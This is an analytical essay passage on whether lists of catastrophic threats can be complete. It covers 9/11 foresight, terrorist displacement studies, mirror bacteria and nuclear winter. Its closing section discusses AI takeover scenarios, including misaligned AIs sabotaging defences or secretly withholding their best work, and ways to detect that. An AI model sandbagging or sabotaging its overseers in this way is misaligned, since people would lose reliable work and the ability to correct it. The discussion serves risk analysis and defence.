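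The cult's subway attack was new as an act of terrorism, but it added no category to the list of what terrorists might do. Governments had made nerve agents since the 1930s and had planned for chemical attacks even longer.

### Aircraft as weapons before September 2001

People often cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the classic case of a plan that nobody had thought of. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official investigation, describes several people who had thought of something close to it:

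| Date | What people reported or imagined |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Algerian hijackers seize an airliner, possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower |
| Early 1995 | A man involved in a plot to bomb airliners says he and an accomplice discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters |
| August 1998 | US intelligence hears that a group of Libyans hopes to crash a plane into the World Trade Center |
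| September 1998 | A source describes a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city |
| 1998 | Officials rehearse on paper how they would stop a stolen jet, loaded with explosives, on its way to Washington |
| August 1999 | Aviation security analysts list a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden might use a hijacking |

Military planners also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from abroad hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because they thought it too unrealistic. In September 1999 a report by the Library of Congress's research division suggested that al-Qaeda suicide bombers could crash an aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA's headquarters or the White House.

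So the method was on several lists, but it was missing from an important one. In 1996 President Clinton asked a commission under Vice President Al Gore to look for weaknesses in aviation security. The Gore Commission consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report mentioned neither suicide hijackings nor the use of aircraft as weapons. The commission was mainly concerned with bombs on planes, though it also criticized lax passenger screening.

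The analysts who listed suicide hijacking in 1999 gave it little weight because they assumed that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to bargain for the release of prisoners, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh". Hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain, so the analysts judged such an attack "an option of last resort". That conclusion followed from their assumption about what the attackers wanted, but the assumption was wrong.

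These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. US intelligence could not corroborate either of the 1998 reports. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. A list that long is nearly complete but gives almost no protection. If officials had picked ten of 10,000 warnings at random to act on, they would have had one chance in a thousand of including any particular one.

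The Commission did accuse the government of a failure of imagination, alongside failures of policy, capability and management. But it wrote that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". Its complaint was that nobody had turned the idea into routine work. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks, which the Commission reduces to four steps:

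1. think about how an opponent might launch a surprise attack;
2. work out what signs would give away the most dangerous possibilities;
3. collect intelligence on those signs;
4. prepare defences, or at least ways to get an earlier warning.

The Commission believed that if analysts had taken even the first step for aircraft, they would soon have noticed a chokepoint, which was the need for somebody willing to die who could fly a large jet. No terrorist group had ever had such a person. Flight schools would then have been an obvious place to look. In July 2001 an FBI report warned of possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warning system, because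 nobody had set the system up to track pilots.

Analysts did regularly use these methods on al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI developers now test for most carefully. It was reasonable to worry about these weapons, but al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 9/11 without any of them. I think 9/11 is a weaker example for the open-list side than people usually suppose, because the plan was foreseeable and had a step worth guarding. It also counts against expecting a list to protect people just because the right item is on it.

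### What metal detectors did

A defender who does act on a list may only send attackers elsewhere. Displacement, an attacker's shift to another method or target after defenders have hardened one, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the attackers would otherwise have done. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tried to estimate it from the number of international terrorist attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. In general form, their kind of model is:

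yₜ = a + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₖyₜ₋ₖ + cDₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the list of counts for quarter t, such as hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations. The B terms allow recent counts of each type of attack to predict the counts of every other type. Dₜ is 0 before a new policy and 1 afterwards, so c estimates how much the policy changed each count, and eₜ is whatever the model doesn't explain. The researchers can therefore look for a fall in one kind of attack and a rise in another at the same time.

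They examined six policies, including the metal detectors that American airports began using on 5 January 1973 and airports elsewhere soon adopted. Before then the world had more than 16 hijackings a quarter. Sandler reports an estimated 14 fewer hijackings a quarter after the detectors arrived, but almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that the detectors may even have increased casualties, because kidnappings in the 1970s hurt more people than hijackings did.

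Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but attackers assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings. Some hijackers got past the metal detectors with plastic guns or bottles of liquid they said was flammable, and hijackings became more common again between 1978 and 1981.

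The estimates are less certain than they look because a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in early 1973 also picks up anything else that changed then, such as the agreement against hijacking that the United States and Cuba signed that February. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackings by motive. Their database covered 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003, according to START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*. They found fewer new attempts after airports introduced screening, but the policies they examined reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims and had no clear effect on hijackings by terrorists. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba was unlikely to turn to kidnapping instead, so if detectors mostly stopped such people, something else may explain part of the rise in kidnappings.

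Pooling the research does not settle the matter. CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to crime research, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, the studies found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. But four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. According to Public Safety Canada, the same review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure.

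### How complete displacement is

Later research suggests that attackers switch less readily than the metal detector study implies, at least over long distances. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether the security measures that followed 9/11 shifted attacks on American targets from the United States to other countries. Between 1994 and 2013, attacks on American targets fell both inside and outside the United States. They argue that most groups hostile to America are fighting local wars and find distant attacks very difficult, so tighter security in the United States barely affected their activities. The American military campaign against al-Qaeda, which began at about the same time, may also have contributed to the fall.

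The attacks that remained were deadlier. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. At those rates, attacks would have to fall by almost two-thirds to keep the number of fatal ones from rising. Much of the change came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and without those countries the rise was about 18 percentage points. Hardening doesn't seem to have made attacks on the protected targets themselves deadlier. University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes 31 years of data in which attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets showed no such increase after governments strengthened security.

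Armed groups switch more easily to options similar to those they already use. Onder (2024) found in *Target Hardening and Non-State Armed Groups' Target Selection* that armed groups in India turned to soft targets, including civilians, when the state hardened others. The groups attacked soft targets less often when their attacks on hard ones were succeeding, which suggests that soft targets were their second choice.

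Defenders can gain even when attackers switch to their second choice of method. If 80% of attackers switch to a method that does half as much harm and the rest give up, the expected harm falls by 60%. But if they all switch to a method that does twice as much harm, the expected harm doubles. Some attackers may not switch at all, because attacking a well-defended target impresses people more. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* argues that as airport security became stricter, al-Qaeda began to count even bombs that failed to explode there as successes.

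### Choosing which new threats to plan for

Planners can't respond to every scenario, so *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) proposes two questions for deciding which ones matter. The first is whether a novel threat is a "niche threat" that existing security can cover, in which case planners should not build a separate defence against it. The second is which of the remaining threats attackers are most likely to carry out successfully, and the paper recommends giving those the most attention.

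This advice is sensible, and it addresses Clarke's problem better than a longer list would. But I doubt that it would have worked smoothly in 2001. A suicide hijacking looks like a niche threat, a variant of the hijackings that airports already screened for. Some ordinary measures, such as stronger cockpit doors and air marshals on domestic flights, would have helped. But airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate, and cooperation was the worst response to attackers who wanted to crash the plane. Jackson and Frelinger make an exception for threats that reveal a significant new vulnerability, but noticing that the exception applies takes the kind of analysis that nobody did.

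The answer to their second question can also go out of date. A threat that is hard to carry out today belongs near the bottom of the ranking, but it may move up if AI makes the hard step easier.

### From human groups to AI

The record is fairly relevant to people who use AI as a helper. They will still want what terrorists have usually wanted, which is attention, concessions and recruits. Most of these aims don't require mass death, and guns and bombs will still be available. AI matters more to the few who, like Aum's leaders, want far more destruction than they know how to cause.

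But the shift to new methods could be sudden. In the earlier example, the new method did 4 units of damage on average because it worked only once in a hundred attempts. If AI raised that to once in twenty, the average would be 20 units, four times that of the familiar method. Fifty years of data showing almost no interest in unusual weapons would not have helped anyone predict the shift, because the data came from a time when those weapons were a bad choice. AI would have less effect if the main obstacle were a material it can't supply.

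Much of the reassuring evidence on displacement depends on human limits. The groups that Hsu and colleagues studied stayed with local targets because they had local enemies and few people able to operate abroad. An AI acting for itself need not have a home region, and many copies of it could prepare different routes at the same time, so it might switch between them much more easily.

AI could also relax the limits on defenders. In the 1990s the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts. If one analyst needed a week to take a warning through the Commission's four steps, 100,000 warnings would have kept 40 analysts busy for about 50 years. Many of the warnings concerned the same few methods, so the real task was smaller, and AI could now do much of it in days. This would help against methods that somebody had already reported or imagined, and the defence failed against such a method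 in 2001.

The record is much less informative about a superior optimizer, since none of the 168,003 attacks came from one. Dolnik's finding that terrorists never use completely new technologies applies to people with little time and few laboratories. Still, the mistake aviation analysts made in 1999 could easily recur. They identified the right method of attack but discounted it because it did not suit the goals they attributed to the attacker. Assessors make the same kind of assumption when they dismiss a route to catastrophe because an AI would not survive it.

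## Mirror bacteria and other late additions to the list of catastrophes

Aviation analysts listed suicide hijacking as a possibility two years before September 2001 but gave it little weight. Biologists had known mirror bacteria were a possibility for more than three decades, but until recently hardly any of them examined the danger. People who think the list of catastrophes is open-ended can cite mirror bacteria as one that experts overlooked, though those who rely on chokepoints can reply that they are only another engineered pathogen, which nobody can yet make.

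### Life the other way round

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and their DNA of right-handed ones, and mirror bacteria would reverse both. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that such bacteria could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

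Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together, as a right hand fits a right glove. Inside a mirror bacterium everything would still fit, so it should function as well as its natural counterpart. But *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that several of the body's defences could fail against it together. Immune cells detect bacteria with handed receptors, which might not fit a mirror bacterium. The body also cuts up bacterial proteins to help it produce antibodies, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and don't reliably lead to antibodies. A healthy immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the person.

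Outside the body, bacteria have predators, including viruses called bacteriophages, which are one of the main causes of bacterial death. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he is completely sure mirror bacteria would resist normal bacteriophages. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria might resist many other predators too. They could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and fatally infected a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

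Mirror bacteria would survive outdoors only if they reproduced at least as fast as they died, and nobody has measured how those rates would compare. Many natural nutrients are handed too, so mirror bacteria might feed badly and reproduce slowly, but without predators they might also die slowly. In soil where natural bacteria reproduce exactly as fast as they die, a mirror strain that reproduced half as fast would spread if it died a quarter as fast, but dwindle if it died three-quarters as fast. Adamala and colleagues consider growth outside the laboratory plausible. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage".

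### From a short warning to a long report

After a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University published a brief warning in *Science*. They wrote that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that scientists should think hard about this before starting (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). In 2010 a story in *Wired* warned that a mirror microbe able to live on sunlight could destroy life as we know it. Neither warning led to a serious study.

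*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate and recommended funding for the first steps. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool, and says that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation awarded a grant to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. The grant was $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, or $4 million according to Ireland.

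At about the same time, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological dangers, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries over dinner to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. He says something about the problem was new to each of them, and none could reassure him.

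By early 2024 these conversations had become a formal investigation. The group hypothesized that mirror cells would pose an existential threat, and asked experts to refute this. RAND's extinction team had started from the opposite kind of hypothesis, that no AI scenario was conclusively an extinction threat. Either kind is hard to refute when there is little evidence, so the choice of hypothesis can largely determine the conclusion.

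The expert reviewers assessed the danger for themselves. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against practically any shape. He changed his mind after working through the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader before the body starts making antibodies. Glass says the discussions made him feel ill, because his work of the previous 20 years might be helping to make the catastrophe possible.

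In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had hoped to make mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Scientists rarely campaign against their own research, which is a reason to believe they are sincere, but it isn't evidence of how an immune system would respond.

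Official bodies have since responded quickly, though the danger doesn't exist yet. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life cells. In February 2026 WHO called catastrophic harm plausible and said that nobody had thoroughly assessed the risks until building mirror life began to look possible. In March a brief from the *Mirror Life* project of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines, as low. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, say that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the warning in *Science* don't believe anyone is now trying to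 make mirror bacteria.

### What the doubters say

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and might hold back useful medicines. Adamala and colleagues also expected mirror life to be at least a decade away, and they recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They and Zhu disagree mainly about a few kinds of research that fall between this work and making mirror organisms, which could help to make drugs but might also bring mirror organisms closer. Zhu would also prefer rules that cover all kinds of unnatural molecules and organisms, since others besides mirror ones might harm people.

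Ellington doubts the danger itself, and told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race. He also said that so much is unknown that risk assessment is very difficult, so nobody should take the number literally. But it illustrates how a long list can lead people to neglect a danger that sounds unlikely. A government that worked through Ellington's list in order would have to deal with 381 other problems first, and would give mirror bacteria about as little attention as they got between 1992 and 2019.

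The immunology is less settled than the headlines suggest. Some doubters point out that glycans, the carbohydrates that coat cells, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of a non-profit that grew out of the *Science* warning. According to the proceedings, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants still wanted to know:

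- how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror proteins or cells, and how it would respond to repeated exposure over a long time;
- whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, and how they would compete for nutrients;
- whether natural predators would eat them;
- whether and how they would evolve.

These gaps are large because the answers together determine whether mirror bacteria would be a global catastrophe or a laboratory curiosity. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Another raised survivorship bias, because biologists know which organisms survive in the wild mainly from studying those that did.

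Esvelt replies that nobody has yet seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything. That is weaker support than it seems, because few people have tried to test the claim. Researchers could test parts of it without making anything dangerous. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says that with a laboratory and some money, it shouldn't be hard to check whether immune systems detect mirror molecules. A clear immune response would count against the warning, which makes it easier to test than the general claim that an AI would find some unlisted route.

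### An old category with few working defences

Mirror bacteria don't add a new broad category to a list of catastrophes that already includes "engineered pathogen". But the defences people have built against pathogens mostly target life of the usual handedness.

| Existing defence | Would it work against mirror bacteria? |
|---|---|
| Legal controls on listed pathogens | Not until someone adds an organism that doesn't exist |
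| Natural immunity | Probably weakened, but nobody knows how much |
| Antibiotics | Only a few |
| Vaccines | None exists, though new ones should be possible |
| Laboratory containment | Yes, until a person makes a mistake or equipment fails |
| Heat, bleach and fine filters | Yes, wherever people can use them |
| The difficulty of making the organism | Yes, for now |

Lists, immunity, antibiotics and vaccines all depend on recognising the particular invader. Heat, bleach and locked laboratories don't, but heat and bleach can't sterilise a forest. WHO expects that it would probably be impossible to develop and deploy countermeasures for every affected species. Glass says that none of the *Science* authors could think of a countermeasure effective enough to save the biosphere. The first cases might also go unnoticed, since the UN board warns that existing public-health tools could fail to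 detect a mirror organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that a way of detecting mirror life may now be available, but detection is of limited use without a treatment.

The defence therefore consists almost entirely of stopping anyone from making the organism. The warning calls for funders to refuse to pay for the work, for governments to consider monitoring certain purchases, and for rules that leave several difficult and expensive steps in the way of anyone who tries. Those steps protect people well today because even the best laboratories cannot yet complete them. The UN board expects continued progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, which would mean more people might try.

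So the case supports each side on a different point. The broad category was already on the list, but listing it did not lead anyone to prepare for mirror bacteria. On the other hand, the surprise was an idea, and a working organism is still a long way off. If someone had discovered an equally large danger that was cheap and easy to produce, the warning might have come too late, or publishing it might have been a mistake.

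The danger of mirror bacteria became clear only when people combined knowledge from at least three subjects, none of which required a secret or a new law of nature. Glass says that the chemists did not know how far the synthetic biologists had got, that the biologists did not know about the chemists' progress, and that nobody had thought to examine the immune system seriously. Since experts overlooked this combination for so long, there may well be other dangerous ones. There are 161,700 ways to choose three fields from 100, too many to hold a workshop for each. An AI that had read the literature of all 100 fields could go through the combinations much faster than people could, whether it was working for defenders or attackers.

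The long delay was partly reasonable. In 1992 chemists had made a single mirror protein, and Relman says that even 20 years ago the argument was almost entirely theoretical. The mistake was that nobody planned to revisit the question as the technology improved, so in 2019 a public agency was paying for the work before anyone had studied the risk. Many people still tell Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe that it is too early to act, and she asks them what signs would show that it no longer is. An entry on a list would be more useful if it named such a sign, for example a laboratory result that automatically leads to a new assessment.

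### Ozone and nuclear winter

Mirror bacteria are unusual among late additions because people recognised the danger before anyone had created them. By contrast, companies began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s. These gases seemed safe because they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

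Nuclear winter took almost as long to recognise. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences reported on the global effects of a large nuclear war. It examined fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, but largely overlooked smoke and expected only a modest effect on the climate. The Swedish journal *Ambio* later asked the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks to study the atmosphere after a nuclear war, and in 1982 they realised that burning forests and cities could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. A year later Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that inland temperatures might fall to between −15 and −25 °C, and made the term "nuclear winter" famous.

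By then nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in a full-scale war, it might have darkened the sky over countries outside the conflict, and no American or Soviet government adviser had calculated that this could happen.

"Nuclear war" was already on lists of catastrophes before people recognized that it could cause harvests to fail on other continents, just as "engineered pathogen" was before the warning about mirror bacteria. Recognizing this danger changed which preparations would help. A fallout shelter can protect a family from radiation for a few weeks, but it can't prevent a famine abroad, which food reserves might.

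Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic climate model and found much milder cooling than earlier studies had, which some people called a nuclear autumn. Since 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues have found with modern models that the cooling could last about a decade, but critics argue that these studies overestimate how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Researchers may wait similarly long to learn how dangerous mirror bacteria are, even if every list of catastrophes includes them.

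Experts can also remove an item from the list. In 1942, early in the American atomic bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that the reaction would lose energy too fast to sustain itself, and the bomb tests confirmed this. Immunologists may one day rule out a catastrophe from mirror bacteria too, though they would need experiments as well as calculations.

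### Leaving a space for the unforeseen

Some authors reserve a place on their lists for whatever they have missed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a list of existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He divided them into four groups and included an entry called "something unforeseen" in more than one. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were, and put the unforeseen seventh of eleven, above natural disease and asteroid impacts. Mirror bacteria would belong under a separate entry for genetically engineered biological agents, which he ranked higher.

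Toby Ord, another philosopher, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that there is a one-in-30 chance of some unforeseen man-made risk causing an existential catastrophe within a century. That is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics, more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war, and a fifth of his total of one in six for all existential risks. Ord warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

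Ord's main reason for taking unforeseen risks seriously is historical. If someone had asked leading scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of those in his book. This is good evidence that lists leave out important things, but it doesn't show how probable a catastrophe is, because none of the risks those scientists would have missed has destroyed humanity so far. Our survival is also only weak evidence against Ord's estimate. If the chance is one in 30 per century, we should expect a century to pass without such a catastrophe about 97% of the time.

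A general argument limits the risk from all natural dangers, including those that nobody has listed. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If all natural dangers together had a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true risk is therefore probably lower. The argument is weakened by the fact that nobody would be here to make it if humans had died out, but the long survival of many other species supports the same conclusion. No one can make this argument about technologies that are a few decades old, or about an AI more capable than any that has existed.

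Bostrom's entry and Ord's number, like the "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's table, give defenders nothing specific to guard. But including such an entry makes readers less likely to mistake the list for a complete one.

### Whether the rate of additions says what remains

Chlorofluorocarbons, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria make three man-made additions in the 50 years to 2024, or 0.06 a year. The gap between the relevant technology and the first serious analysis was about 44 years for chlorofluorocarbons, 38 for nuclear winter and 32 for mirror bacteria, counting from the first mirror protein. The average is 38 years. If new dangers keep arising at a steady rate, and each waits about as long before anyone takes it seriously, then:

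dangers still waiting ≈ additions per year × average wait = 0.06 × 38 ≈ 2.3

On these assumptions, about two dangers of a similar kind may already be possible in principle without being on anyone's serious list. The estimate is unreliable because it rests on only three hand-picked cases, and someone who classes them as pollution, nuclear war and engineered pathogens will count no additions at all. The average also includes only dangers that people eventually recognised, so counting any that have gone unrecognised for much longer would raise the estimate.

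A period without additions isn't good evidence that the list is nearly complete, because the rate of additions depends on how hard people search as well as how much there is to find. Hardly anyone looked into mirror life between 1992 and 2019, and nobody studied it thoroughly. A decade without additions would be more reassuring if many capable people from different fields, with AI to help them, had spent it looking for dangers.

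More searching should shorten the time people take to recognise a new danger, and the three gaps above do get shorter. But AI may also speed up the research that creates new dangers. If it doubled the rate at which they arise and halved the time people take to recognise them, the number still unrecognised at any moment would stay the same, but defenders would have to deal with twice as many new ones every decade.

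## Whether hardening the known chokepoints is enough

The main defence against mirror bacteria is to stop anyone from making them. For most other dangers, people can also prepare for an attack so that it fails or does less harm. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, these preparations might work even against attacks that nobody has foreseen.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, defence achieves almost nothing. A superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 releases several engineered diseases at once in 2030, and drones kill the few survivors. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's assumptions about AI for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from them. He argues that if the world's strongest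 AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

### Clean air, safe software and loyal advisers

Most of Buterin's biological defences would work without anyone knowing which disease was coming. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air, sensors would let people detect an infection within hours, and treatments would strengthen the immune system in general. He guesses that these measures would cut the spread of airborne diseases by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, and concludes that not even measles could keep spreading.

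Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Buterin's three factors multiply to 18, so together they would cut R for measles, usually estimated at 12 to 18, to between about 0.7 and 1. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, but at exactly 1 each case leads to one more on average and the disease can linger. His claim about measles therefore only just holds, and only if the three measures work independently. In practice they would overlap. For example, cleaning the office air prevents fewer infections if infected people are already staying at home.

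Coverage is a bigger problem. If the measures reach only a share c of the transmission, the new reproduction number is:

R′ = R × (1 − c + c/18)

With 80% coverage, the reproduction number of a disease that spreads about as easily as the original strain of Covid-19 would fall from 3 to about 0.7, which is low enough to stop it. For a disease that spreads like measles, the number would fall from 15 to about 3.7, so the disease would keep spreading. Stopping it would take about 99% coverage, which would mean cleaning the air in nearly every home as well as in schools and offices.

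Partial coverage would still give people more time to respond. If nothing else slowed the disease, one case with R = 15 would lead to about 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection. With R = 3.7, it would lead to about 660, which health workers would have a much better chance of tracing.

Buterin admits that these arguments don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks neither could give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and that people can more easily see how to defend against them. He may be right about the speed, but mirror bacteria might live in soil and infect crops, and clean indoor air would do little to prevent that.

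In software, Buterin expects the attackers' advantage to be temporary. If only attackers had a capable AI, it would find many flaws, but once developers have equally good AI, they can look for flaws before releasing their code. He thinks bugs will remain where security matters little or where people's intentions are hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a fair reply to scenarios in which an AI is brilliant at attack and useless at defence, but it doesn't address an AI that could write secure code and chooses not to. Buterin's evidence is also thin, because he extends a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool.

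Buterin proposes countering persuasion by giving people AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader. Getting everyone to use such advisers would be slow, so Buterin would be satisfied at first if the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most had them.

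These defences depend on three preconditions:

- local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all;
- the leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once;
- the leading AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. All three concern who controls the defences, and together they nearly amount to assuming that the AI has not already taken over. His argument is therefore strongest against an AI that still has to win by force, and much weaker against one that people have invited to run their governments and armies.

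He adds that the defences could succeed without guaranteeing that humanity wins. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly AI working with a technology company could foil any particular strategy, such as an attack with engineered diseases, but he doubts that such an AI would exist. In the AI 2027 scenario, the first superintelligences are all misaligned, and they could use their lead to absorb rival companies or drive them out of business. People would then be asking the attackers to build the defences, and the AIs would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans.

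In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can name, so showing that the methods in the story might fail does not help much. This is the open-list argument, and Buterin's general defences partly answer it. Clean air hinders any airborne disease, including one that nobody has imagined, but does nothing against methods that don't use the air. Demski also objects that if the best AIs were allied with each other, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version. Even thousands of competing developers might not prevent this if they all trained their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

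Tom Davidson, who warned about AI-enabled coups, replies that an AI that held back its best work would risk getting caught. A company's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back.

Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what counts as suspicious. He says that if outside experts listed ten ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI was doing none of them, few people would take this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, Davidson's co-author on coups, answers that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded the changes, and that a company whose whole staff insisted on good defences would have similar influence over its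 AIs. Kokotajlo concedes this, but expects the company's leaders to trust the AI while only a few junior employees worry.

Davidson's test is worth running because it takes little effort and could catch a careless saboteur. However, it can only reveal missing ideas that human experts can think of themselves, so it is least useful against the kind of surprise that concerns Demski.

They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because a takeover would take years, and so would building the physical defences against it. Davidson's point is strong for factories and air filters but weaker for software, where a small lead can be decisive, as it was on AISI's test network.

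Yudkowsky, who says he had not read Buterin's essay, argues from experience that people don't build defences in advance. He asks why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. Even after Covid-19, he says, governments did not shut down risky research on viruses, let alone invest heavily in fast defences. The Covid vaccines both support and weaken his argument. Companies developed them in under a year, far faster than almost anyone had expected, but more than a million people died before the first vaccinations. Filters and sensors would have to be in place before an outbreak.

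### Defending at the point of harm

Buterin proposes defences for a world that may soon contain superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon, but they recommend many of the same measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences belong where an attack does its harm, because an AI model often lacks the information to determine how its output will be used. A persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or a fraud. A model that refused to write such emails would be useless to honest customers, while email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences of this kind to help against a misaligned AI too.

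These defences require less knowledge of the attacker, but someone still has to know where the harm will arrive. For example, an email filter can't stop fraud committed by telephone.

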